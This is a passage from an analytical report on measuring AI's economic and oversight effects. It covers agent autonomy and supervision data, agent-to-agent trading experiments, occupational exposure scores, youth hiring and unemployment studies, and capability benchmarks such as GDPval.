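The number of prompts is an imperfect measure of how much a person decided. One long prompt can set out an article's argument, tone and length, and Claude Code can also load standing instructions from a project's files. Thirteen rounds in a chat may consist of little more than "shorter" and "try again". The autonomy score should capture some of this, since it depends on what Claude had to decide. But nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much delegation as the step from 4 to 5, so a gap of 0.37 points doesn't correspond to a known amount of delegation. An average can also stay flat while a few important uses move to the top of the scale.

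OpenAI's "doing" label is less specific, since it doesn't show how many of the choices the user had already made.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines supervision more directly by recording how long agents work and when people step in. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Its data consist of complete sessions from one product, Claude Code, and single actions from thousands of customers' systems that use the API.

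The median stretch of independent work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was stopped. The length exceeded by one stretch in a thousand rose from about 25 minutes at the end of September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and people came back from their holidays to more narrowly defined work. The rise had been smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models were only part of the reason for it, and that existing models could already work with more autonomy than users gave them.

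By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic infers that people continue to oversee Claude as they gain experience, but switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

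This reading is reasonable, and it shows why neither number is enough alone. A user may approve every action without reading it, or turn approvals off and still pay close attention. An interruption shows that the user was watching, but not necessarily that they overruled Claude. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone.

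Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so how many decisions reach a person depends partly on that training. A future model that asked less often could shift decisions from people to AI even if users never chose to delegate more.

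For the API, the study analyzed 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on highly complex ones. Checking each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps.

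These API figures are less certain than those for Claude Code. API records don't link requests to one another, so Anthropic can see an agent's action but not what the agent did before or after it. For example, one group of calls placed cryptocurrency trades for profit. Claude rated these 7.7 for autonomy on a separate scale from 1 to 10, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. A customer's staff might also review an agent's work later, which the data would not show. Because the sample consists of actions, an agent that edits files all day counts many times more than one that makes a single loan decision.

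### Decisions in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the clearest attempt to separate execution from decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session, labels each one as planning or execution, and attributes it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions cover matters such as which files to change and what code to write.

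On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. This somewhat supports the view that people can delegate most of the work and stay in charge. It also shows that the automation label carries little information, since two sessions in which Claude wrote all the code could differ completely in who chose the goal.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt depended on how Claude and the user divided the decisions. The average was about ten. It was about eight when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

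But long chains of actions were also typical of users with expertise in their task. Claude rated each user's expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check and who corrected whom. In a typical novice's session, each prompt led to five actions and about 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert's. The difference remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of work. Experts can hand over more at once because they give better instructions, and they can probably also judge the result better. So a rise in the amount of work per prompt could mean that people are losing control of AI or that they are getting better at using it.

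The split between planning and execution has weaknesses too. Some execution decisions matter a great deal to other people. In a program that screens job applicants, a coding detail such as how to handle a missing employment date may determine who gets an interview. The split can also overstate the user's role in planning. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, the classifier may credit the user with the decision, even though Claude chose the options.

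The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where an agent works without human involvement. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity and says that finding a way to measure it is a priority. The 70 percent therefore describes only sessions in which a person was present, nearly all of which concerned software or work done with a coding tool. It cannot be assumed to hold for an agent that handles insurance claims overnight. For a warning system, the trend would matter more than the level. A fall in people's share of planning decisions, first in coding and then elsewhere, would be much better evidence of lost influence than a rise in automation.

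### Agents that deal with other agents

All these measures assume that a person gives the instructions, an assumption that is becoming less safe. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an emerging layer of the economy in which agents trade and coordinate faster than people can directly oversee. Tomašev and colleagues expect this layer to be highly permeable, meaning that what happens among the agents spills over into the human economy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people, and that some institutions may eventually consist only of agents. Wilmers and colleagues report that inside Anthropic, interactive agents already worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026.

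Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested on a small scale what happens when people let AI agents trade for them. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with $100 each to spend, then haggled in a marketplace on the office messaging system and closed deals without asking anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard of the same model its new owner already had.

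Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people's agent was Opus and others' was Haiku, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fair middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The company warns that people with worse agents might not realize they are losing out. This also limits how well surveys can warn of the problem, because people cannot report a disadvantage they have not noticed.

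Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel, followed in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agent put pairs of these books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with an average of 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The market still fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, although they traded well.

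Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, too, telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. If this holds in larger markets, people could keep the formal right to instruct their agents, but what they get would depend more on which model they can afford. Both experiments involved Anthropic's own staff and low stakes, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

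Such trades would be hard to record accurately in the usage statistics. Suppose the baker's agent negotiates the price of flour with the mill's agent, which runs on Claude. The baker's agent would appear as the user in the mill's records. The classifier might label ten rounds of offers and counteroffers as task iteration, which counts as augmentation, although no person took part. If both agents ran on Claude, the negotiation could enter the data twice, once from each side. If the baker's agent ran on another company's model, Anthropic would see only the mill's side.

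Unlike usage logs, Project Swap included each person's own ranking to compare with the agent's choices. A similar check on real purchases or hiring decisions would show how closely agents follow the people they act for. It would require asking those people what they wanted, because no classifier can recover that from a conversation between two machines.

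## Linking AI use to jobs, unemployment and pay

Usage logs record the work that people bring to Claude, but not what happens to the people who used to do it. Finding that out requires connecting the logs with data on employment and pay. Anthropic's economists score each occupation by how much of its work already appears in the logs, then check whether workers in high-scoring occupations are doing worse than others. This comparison is one of the first places to look for signs that employers are starting to need fewer people, which would weaken implicit alignment.

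### From tasks to occupations

Earlier research mostly scored occupations by what AI could do. The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if the model would need extra software, and none otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the share of its tasks that a model could speed up. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the ratings describe a language model of early 2023. The raters assumed it could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts.

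In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined these ratings with Anthropic's usage data from August and November 2025. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's tasks already seen in work use of Claude, with automated use weighted more heavily. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, restate the formula. A task scores zero if it accounts for fewer than 100 queries or if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as infeasible. Any other task scores

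0.5 + 0.5 × automated share,

where the automated share is the part of the task's use that counts as automation. A task that people only ever work on together with Claude scores 0.5, and one that they always hand over scores 1. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

Take an order clerk at a flour mill (the figures are invented):

| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Task score | Contribution |
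|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering orders | 50% | Automated | 1 | 50% |
| Answering complaints | 30% | Augmented | 0.5 | 15% |
| Counting sacks in the warehouse | 20% | None seen | 0 | 0% |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | | 65% |

This does not mean that Claude does 65 percent of the clerk's work. Like the earlier coverage figures, the score depends on a threshold. A task scores zero until it reaches 100 queries and at least 0.5 after that, and further queries raise its score only if a larger share of the use is automated. The weights also count advice half as much as execution, even when the advice matters more, as when a manager asks Claude whom to dismiss rather than having it type the dismissal letter.

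Tasks that the raters judged infeasible in 2023 stay at zero no matter how often people now use Claude for them. These tasks make up only about 3 percent of usage, but new abilities that nobody expected in 2023 would appear among them. Massenkoff and McCrory mention updating the ratings as a possible improvement.

The time weights are also estimates, and they come from Claude (*Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026). Weighting tasks by time can greatly change a single occupation's measured exposure. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), 37 percent of actuaries' tasks are highly exposed to AI, but those tasks take up 89 percent of their time. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternative weights and cutoffs and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. A stable ranking is enough to compare the most exposed workers with the least exposed. A warning triggered at a fixed level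 of exposure would also need accurate scores, because every score could be too high or too low without changing the ranking.

### How far use falls short of what is possible

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. In office and administrative work, theoretical exposure is 90 percent. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The average occupation scores 8 percent, according to Steele and Cruz.

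Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow toward the theoretical figure as adoption spreads. Laws, missing software and the need for human checks all slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. Observed exposure may also be lower because people use another company's model. The formula accounts for part of the gap too. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task but always collaborated with it, observed exposure could stop at around half of the theoretical figure.

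In January 2026 Anthropic introduced a related measure, effective AI coverage, the time-weighted share of an occupation's work that Claude could complete successfully. If Claude succeeded at 70 percent of the clerk's orders and complaints, which together take 80 percent of the clerk's time, effective coverage would be 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent. By this measure, data entry keyers and radiologists looked more affected than they did by a plain task count, and teachers and software developers looked less affected.

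Success rates might give earlier warning than usage, because an employer is unlikely to stop hiring people for a task that AI fails a third of the time. On Claude.ai, Claude completed 66 percent of tasks requiring a college degree. However, Claude judged its own success, and the effective coverage measure leaves out API traffic.

Exposure scores also provide little information about decisions, but the occupations with high scores matter for human influence. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared two measures of potential exposure with O\*NET's ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations. Workers tended to have more freedom over their tasks and priorities in jobs that a language model could speed up more. If employers stop filling such jobs, they lose people who made decisions as well as people who carried them out.

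### The unemployment test

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to check whether exposed workers are losing their jobs. Unemployed respondents report their previous occupation, so the economists could give them exposure scores. They compared the highest-scoring quarter of workers with the 30 percent who score zero.

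Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose unemployment rises from 3 to 3.5 percent among exposed workers and from 5 to 5.3 percent among unexposed workers. The increases are 0.5 and 0.3 points, so the estimated effect of exposure is the difference, 0.2 points. This assumes that without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

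That assumption is doubtful because the groups are very different. Just before the release of ChatGPT, exposed workers earned 47 percent more than unexposed workers, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who more often had to work in person. Another shock that affects office workers and cooks differently could be mistaken for an effect of AI, or could hide a real one.

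Since late 2022, unemployment in the two groups has followed similar trends. The estimated effect was slightly above zero, but well within what chance could produce. Setting the cutoff for high exposure anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile did not reveal an increase, and neither did unemployment insurance claims. By July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had repeated the analysis with newer data and still found no relative worsening. McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now".

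*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The test suggests that this change had not begun on a large scale by mid-2026, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because the period he gave runs until 2030. Anthropic deserves credit for the fact that its economists published a result so awkward for their chief executive.

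### Hiring of young workers

An employer can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by leaving vacancies unfilled. This affects people looking for a first job, and the unemployment test can easily miss them. A graduate who never found work as a programmer has no previous occupation to report, and one who stops looking or goes back to university no longer counts as unemployed.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2 percent for occupations with no exposure but fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed occupations, and the two rates diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among older workers.

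The result is only just statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs, chosen different ones or returned to education, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. The chart also originally had the labels for the two groups reversed. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected it on March 8, three days after publication.

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because it captures harm most directly, in that an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. But if employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, unemployment may change late or hardly at all, which would make it a poor warning sign. Gradual disempowerment could happen the same way, with each generation entering fewer of the occupations that institutions depend on while the people already in them keep their jobs until they retire.

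### How large a change the test could detect

Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the project as an early-warning system for a white-collar jobs bust. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point between the changes in the two groups' unemployment rates. Because the exposed group is a quarter of all workers, a difference that size would raise the national rate by only about a quarter of a point, which on its own would look like ordinary variation. In a US labor force of around 170 million, that would be more than 400,000 additional unemployed people.

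Two scenarios in the paper would be easy to detect. If unemployment among exposed workers doubled, as the national rate did in the recession of 2007 to 2009, it would rise from 3 to 6 percent. If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, the rate among exposed workers would rise from 3 to 43 percent, and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent. The test is most useful when the effect is still too small to stand out in the national rate.

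Massenkoff and McCrory say that they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it affected all workers equally. If unemployment increased by three points in both groups, for example, the difference between the increases would be zero. Their approach makes sense as long as AI leaves many tasks untouched. But the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that AI will eventually replace people in nearly all kinds of work, and as the economy approached that point, fewer unaffected workers would remain for comparison.

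Spillovers could make the comparison fail much earlier. If programmers who cannot find work in their field apply for jobs in restaurants, some cooks and waiters may lose out to them. Unemployment then rises among unexposed workers too, and the measured gap between exposed and unexposed workers shrinks even though AI caused both increases. The national unemployment rate would still rise. Anthropic's proposed policy triggers depend on that rate, so they would work even if nobody could establish the cause, but later than a warning based on the gap.

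### Payroll records and their limits

The most detailed outside study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all employed at the same set of firms. The sample is large enough to examine young workers in exposed occupations separately, whereas household surveys include too few of them.

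They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

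The cause was reduced hiring, as in Anthropic's test. Young workers in general became less likely to leave their jobs, and the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. One possible reason for the reduced hiring is that AI is better at replacing book knowledge than knowledge gained on the job, and beginners have mostly book knowledge.

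Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give the strongest evidence that Anthropic's usage data carry information about jobs. They sorted occupations by how much of the related Claude use was automation and how much was augmentation. Youth employment fell in the occupations with the most automation, but not in those with the most augmentation. In a regression that included both measures and overall usage, an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. For workers over 40, more augmentation was associated with slightly faster employment growth. The automation label seems to separate occupations where employers hire fewer beginners from those where they don't, though it may be a crude guide to who makes the decisions.

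The share of the 19 percent that is due to AI is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the figure as a causal estimate. The groups had already moved apart at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. ADP's clients are not typical of all employers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the shortfall for young workers is about 18 percentage points. Education matters most, as adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance.

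The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

### Other explanations and other countries

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in entry-level employment. It makes beginners harder to train, it spread shortly before generative AI did, and it is common in the same occupations. Steele and Cruz summarize a study by Lambert and Schindler of hiring in four countries, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. Jobs' suitability for remote work and for AI had a correlation of 0.7, so the two effects are hard to separate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work alone, most of the gap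 remained, at about 15 points.

Studies of firms rather than occupations can give the opposite result. Steele and Cruz also describe research by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs on nearly 22,000 firms. Those that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2 percent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But they spent only about $33 a month per employee, which seems too little to have caused so much growth. Growing firms may be more willing to buy AI.

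Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. Using the Current Population Survey through August, they found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking generally raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

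This is compatible with the payroll figures. A graduate who fails to find work in marketing and becomes a restaurant manager is employed, and total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9 percent because more of them found work in less exposed occupations. Unemployment figures would show hardly any harm. But the marketing department would have shown that it could manage without a new recruit, and implicit alignment depends on organizations needing human workers.

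The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over two years in both France and the United States while the sector's output has grown. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing programmers' labor, but a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also produce it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect.

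*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews Toronto, 2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study, which found that young people may have a harder time getting a job but that AI is not necessarily the reason. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). If the researchers had looked only at exposed jobs, they could have mistaken a general slump for an effect of AI.

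Evidence from all three countries shows no visible fall in total employment caused by AI so far. The United States and France both show weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which makes a coincidence less likely. But interest rates rose and remote work spread in both countries at around the same time, so their similar results are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

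### Pay and the labor share

AI could also weaken workers' position by limiting their pay, without affecting the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) tested this for the investment firm Apollo with data from the Anthropic Economic Index. Edlich and Slok used difference-in-differences to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment, and concluded that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

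Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a salary of about $72,000, so the estimate seems to refer to the level of pay rather than its yearly growth.

The estimated loss was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 percent for service workers, while the highest earners had no significant loss. This is surprising because Claude is used relatively little for the tasks of the lowest-paid occupations. Low wages also rose unusually fast after the pandemic. If they rose by different amounts in exposed and unexposed occupations, a return to normal after 2023 might look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the payroll data, where firms adjusted employment and left base pay largely alone. The studies cover different groups and different forms of pay,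 so both could be right, but together they don't establish that AI has lowered wages.

The labor share covers the whole economy and doesn't depend on exposure scores. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the 60 percent in Anthropic's scenarios, probably because gross domestic income includes depreciation and taxes on production, and employees' pay leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work.

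A falling labor share is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, even if workers' total pay holds steady, as in Anthropic's scenarios. But the figure does not show that AI is replacing workers. The US labor share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the market power of large firms, among other causes. The AI boom could also lower the labor share without much replacement, because companies that sell chips and computing power make large profits with relatively few employees, so their growth alone shifts income toward capital. Attributing part of the fall to replacement would require evidence that the labor share fell more in industries where AI had taken over more tasks, and that this was not merely the continuation of an older trend. The wage studies are too inconsistent to provide that evidence.

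### Whether usage data came first

So far the usage data have not been a leading indicator of changes in employment. In Massenkoff and McCrory's survey data, hiring of young workers into exposed occupations began to weaken in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the start of the gap after 2022. Anthropic published its first usage data only in February 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported the decline in August 2025, using payroll records, and Anthropic published its own hiring test seven months later.

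Official statistics were not especially quick either. The Current Population Survey interviews so few young people in each occupation that a 14 percent fall in hiring is barely distinguishable from noise. The earliest clear evidence came from a private payroll company, whose records are as timely as usage data and measure jobs directly. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) takes a similar approach with government records, linking exposure scores to new unemployment insurance claims. Claims data can arrive quickly, but they record layoffs, and most of the change so far has been in hiring.

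Theoretical exposure ratings more plausibly preceded the changes in employment. Eloundou and colleagues published theirs in 2023, and youth employment has since declined in the occupations they rated as most exposed. But the same ratings apply to experienced workers in those occupations, whose employment did not fall behind. An official relying on the ratings in 2023 would have expected worse job prospects for nearly everyone in computing. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a similar case in which researchers identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later.

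Observed exposure might predict employment better in future. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth from 2024 to 2034, while theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship. This is weak support, because agreement between forecasts is little evidence of what will happen, and they also note that the Bureau's past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

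A proper test would compare Anthropic's published scores for each occupation with those in its next release, then check whether hiring later falls where exposure has risen most. It would also count the occupations where exposure rose but hiring did not fall. Until someone runs this test, the usage data are better evidence of where existing changes are concentrated than of where the next ones will occur. On the one change that several studies have found, the usage data lagged behind the employment records.

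## Capability tests and economic scenarios as forecasts

Usage data lag because people must adopt AI before their use appears in the logs. A forecast therefore has to start from what AI can do now or may do soon. OpenAI has built a test of professional work called GDPval and has classified occupations by how AI might change them. Anthropic has built an economic model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for 2030.

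### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that usage and adoption figures are lagging indicators. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so testing what a new technology can do should give evidence sooner.

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP. The occupations were chosen because they have high total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on work they had done. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

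For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled results by people and by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which result came from a model, for example because Grok occasionally included its name. Any two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Because ties count in full, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 percent. GPT-5.5 scored well above that, and graders preferred the professional's work in only about 15 percent of comparisons.

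Models have improved further since then. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reruns the tasks and ranks models against each other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866 points, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were within the margin of error. The top 15 entries were all models released since July. The ranking includes no human professionals, so it doesn't measure how far the best models now exceed them.

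### What the test leaves out of a job

In one GDPval task, the sound technician of a touring band must draw a stage plan. The prompt lists the microphones and loudspeakers that each of the five musicians needs. A real technician would first have to get this information from the band, and then improvise if the venue's equipment didn't match the plan. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software.

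Graders may also reward appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that the 2025 models did better on formatted files such as spreadsheets than on plain text, and suggests that neat layout may have swayed the graders. Work can also be better than a colleague's and still contain a serious mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored only 30.7 percent on Surge AI's test of 100 tasks built around documents such as loan agreements and hospital discharge summaries, according to Surge AI.

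GDPval provides an early warning, but its results alone don't show whether employers will respond within months or decades. The best score rose by 37 points in less than a year, while Anthropic's economists still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

GDPval's results suggest how human checking could decline, although the test does not measure who makes decisions. Suppose a professional needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check a model's attempt, and redoes the work whenever the attempt is worse than their own. At the 2025 score, this takes an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours. At GPT-5.5's score, it takes 1 + 0.151 × 7 = 2.1 hours, and checking accounts for almost half of that. As models improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so an employer saves proportionally more by skipping it.

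### OpenAI's sorting of occupations

A capability score cannot show whether an employer will need fewer people. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) tries to get closer to an answer by combining three properties of each of 921 US occupations. Richmond also co-wrote OpenAI's later study of people working outside their own occupation.

One property is theoretical exposure, which Richmond takes from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Another is human necessity, meaning that the occupation needs a person for physical work, legal or professional accountability, or a relationship such as teaching. The last is demand elasticity, or how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy if it became cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models rated necessity and estimated elasticity.

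Higher productivity can either destroy or create jobs, depending on how elastic demand is. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, and AI reduces both the labor needed for each product and its price by 10 percent. If customers then buy 15 percent more, the occupation needs 115 × 0.9 = 103.5 workers. If they buy only 4 percent more, it needs 93.6. Richmond lists graphic designers and software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and firefighters among those with the least.

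The table shows the resulting groups. The use column gives the share of working time spent on exposed tasks that are already common in work-related ChatGPT use. The last column covers the two years to the first quarter of 2026.

| Group | Share of jobs | Rule | Use | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher short-term automation risk | 18% | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little new demand | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
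| Will reorganize, possibly with fewer workers | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little new demand | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough new demand | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear direction yet | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

Richmond regards the usage data as support for the framework because ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the high-risk group as in jobs under less immediate pressure. But use is almost as high in the group where employment could grow. Usage data therefore help to show which jobs are using AI, but not whether employment in them will rise or fall.

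That distinction depends largely on the elasticities, which Richmond acknowledges are the least directly observed part of the framework. They are a language model's estimates, not measurements of how customers responded to price changes. Richmond calls them largely consistent with published research, but the model's figures for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45 (ignoring the minus sign), while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72.

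### The record of occupational forecasts

Unemployment rose most in the group for which Richmond expects the least change, so the result gives no evidence that the framework can be used to predict where job losses will appear first. It doesn't refute the framework either, because Richmond published the framework after the period in question. The group also includes many jobs with little exposure to AI, where unemployment may have risen for other reasons.

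Earlier forecasts give little more reason for confidence. The offshoring predictions and the 2023 exposure ratings both identified work that employers could move or automate, but this was a poor guide to what they would do. Richmond is right to also consider customer demand and whether the work needs a person, though both factors still need to be tested against what actually happens.

Such a test would need a prediction that could prove wrong. Richmond writes that the categories are not job-loss forecasts, and OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* repeats this for the European version. The caution is reasonable, but Richmond also calls the high-risk jobs the clearest candidates for early-warning monitoring. If those jobs fare no worse than others, OpenAI can reply that it never predicted otherwise. The elasticity estimates assume demand takes two to three years to respond,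 so 2028 or 2029 would be a natural time to check the April 2026 groups against actual employment.

### Anthropic's model of the economy in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios either. The paper, written for the Anthropic Institute, shows which economic outcomes would follow from different beliefs about AI. Readers can enter their own assumptions in Anthropic's interactive version.

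Like the Economic Index, the model treats jobs as bundles of tasks. In Anthropic's example, AI may take over charting vital signs from a nurse and help with discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. The nurse may also gain a new task, such as checking how well an AI system prioritizes incoming patients.

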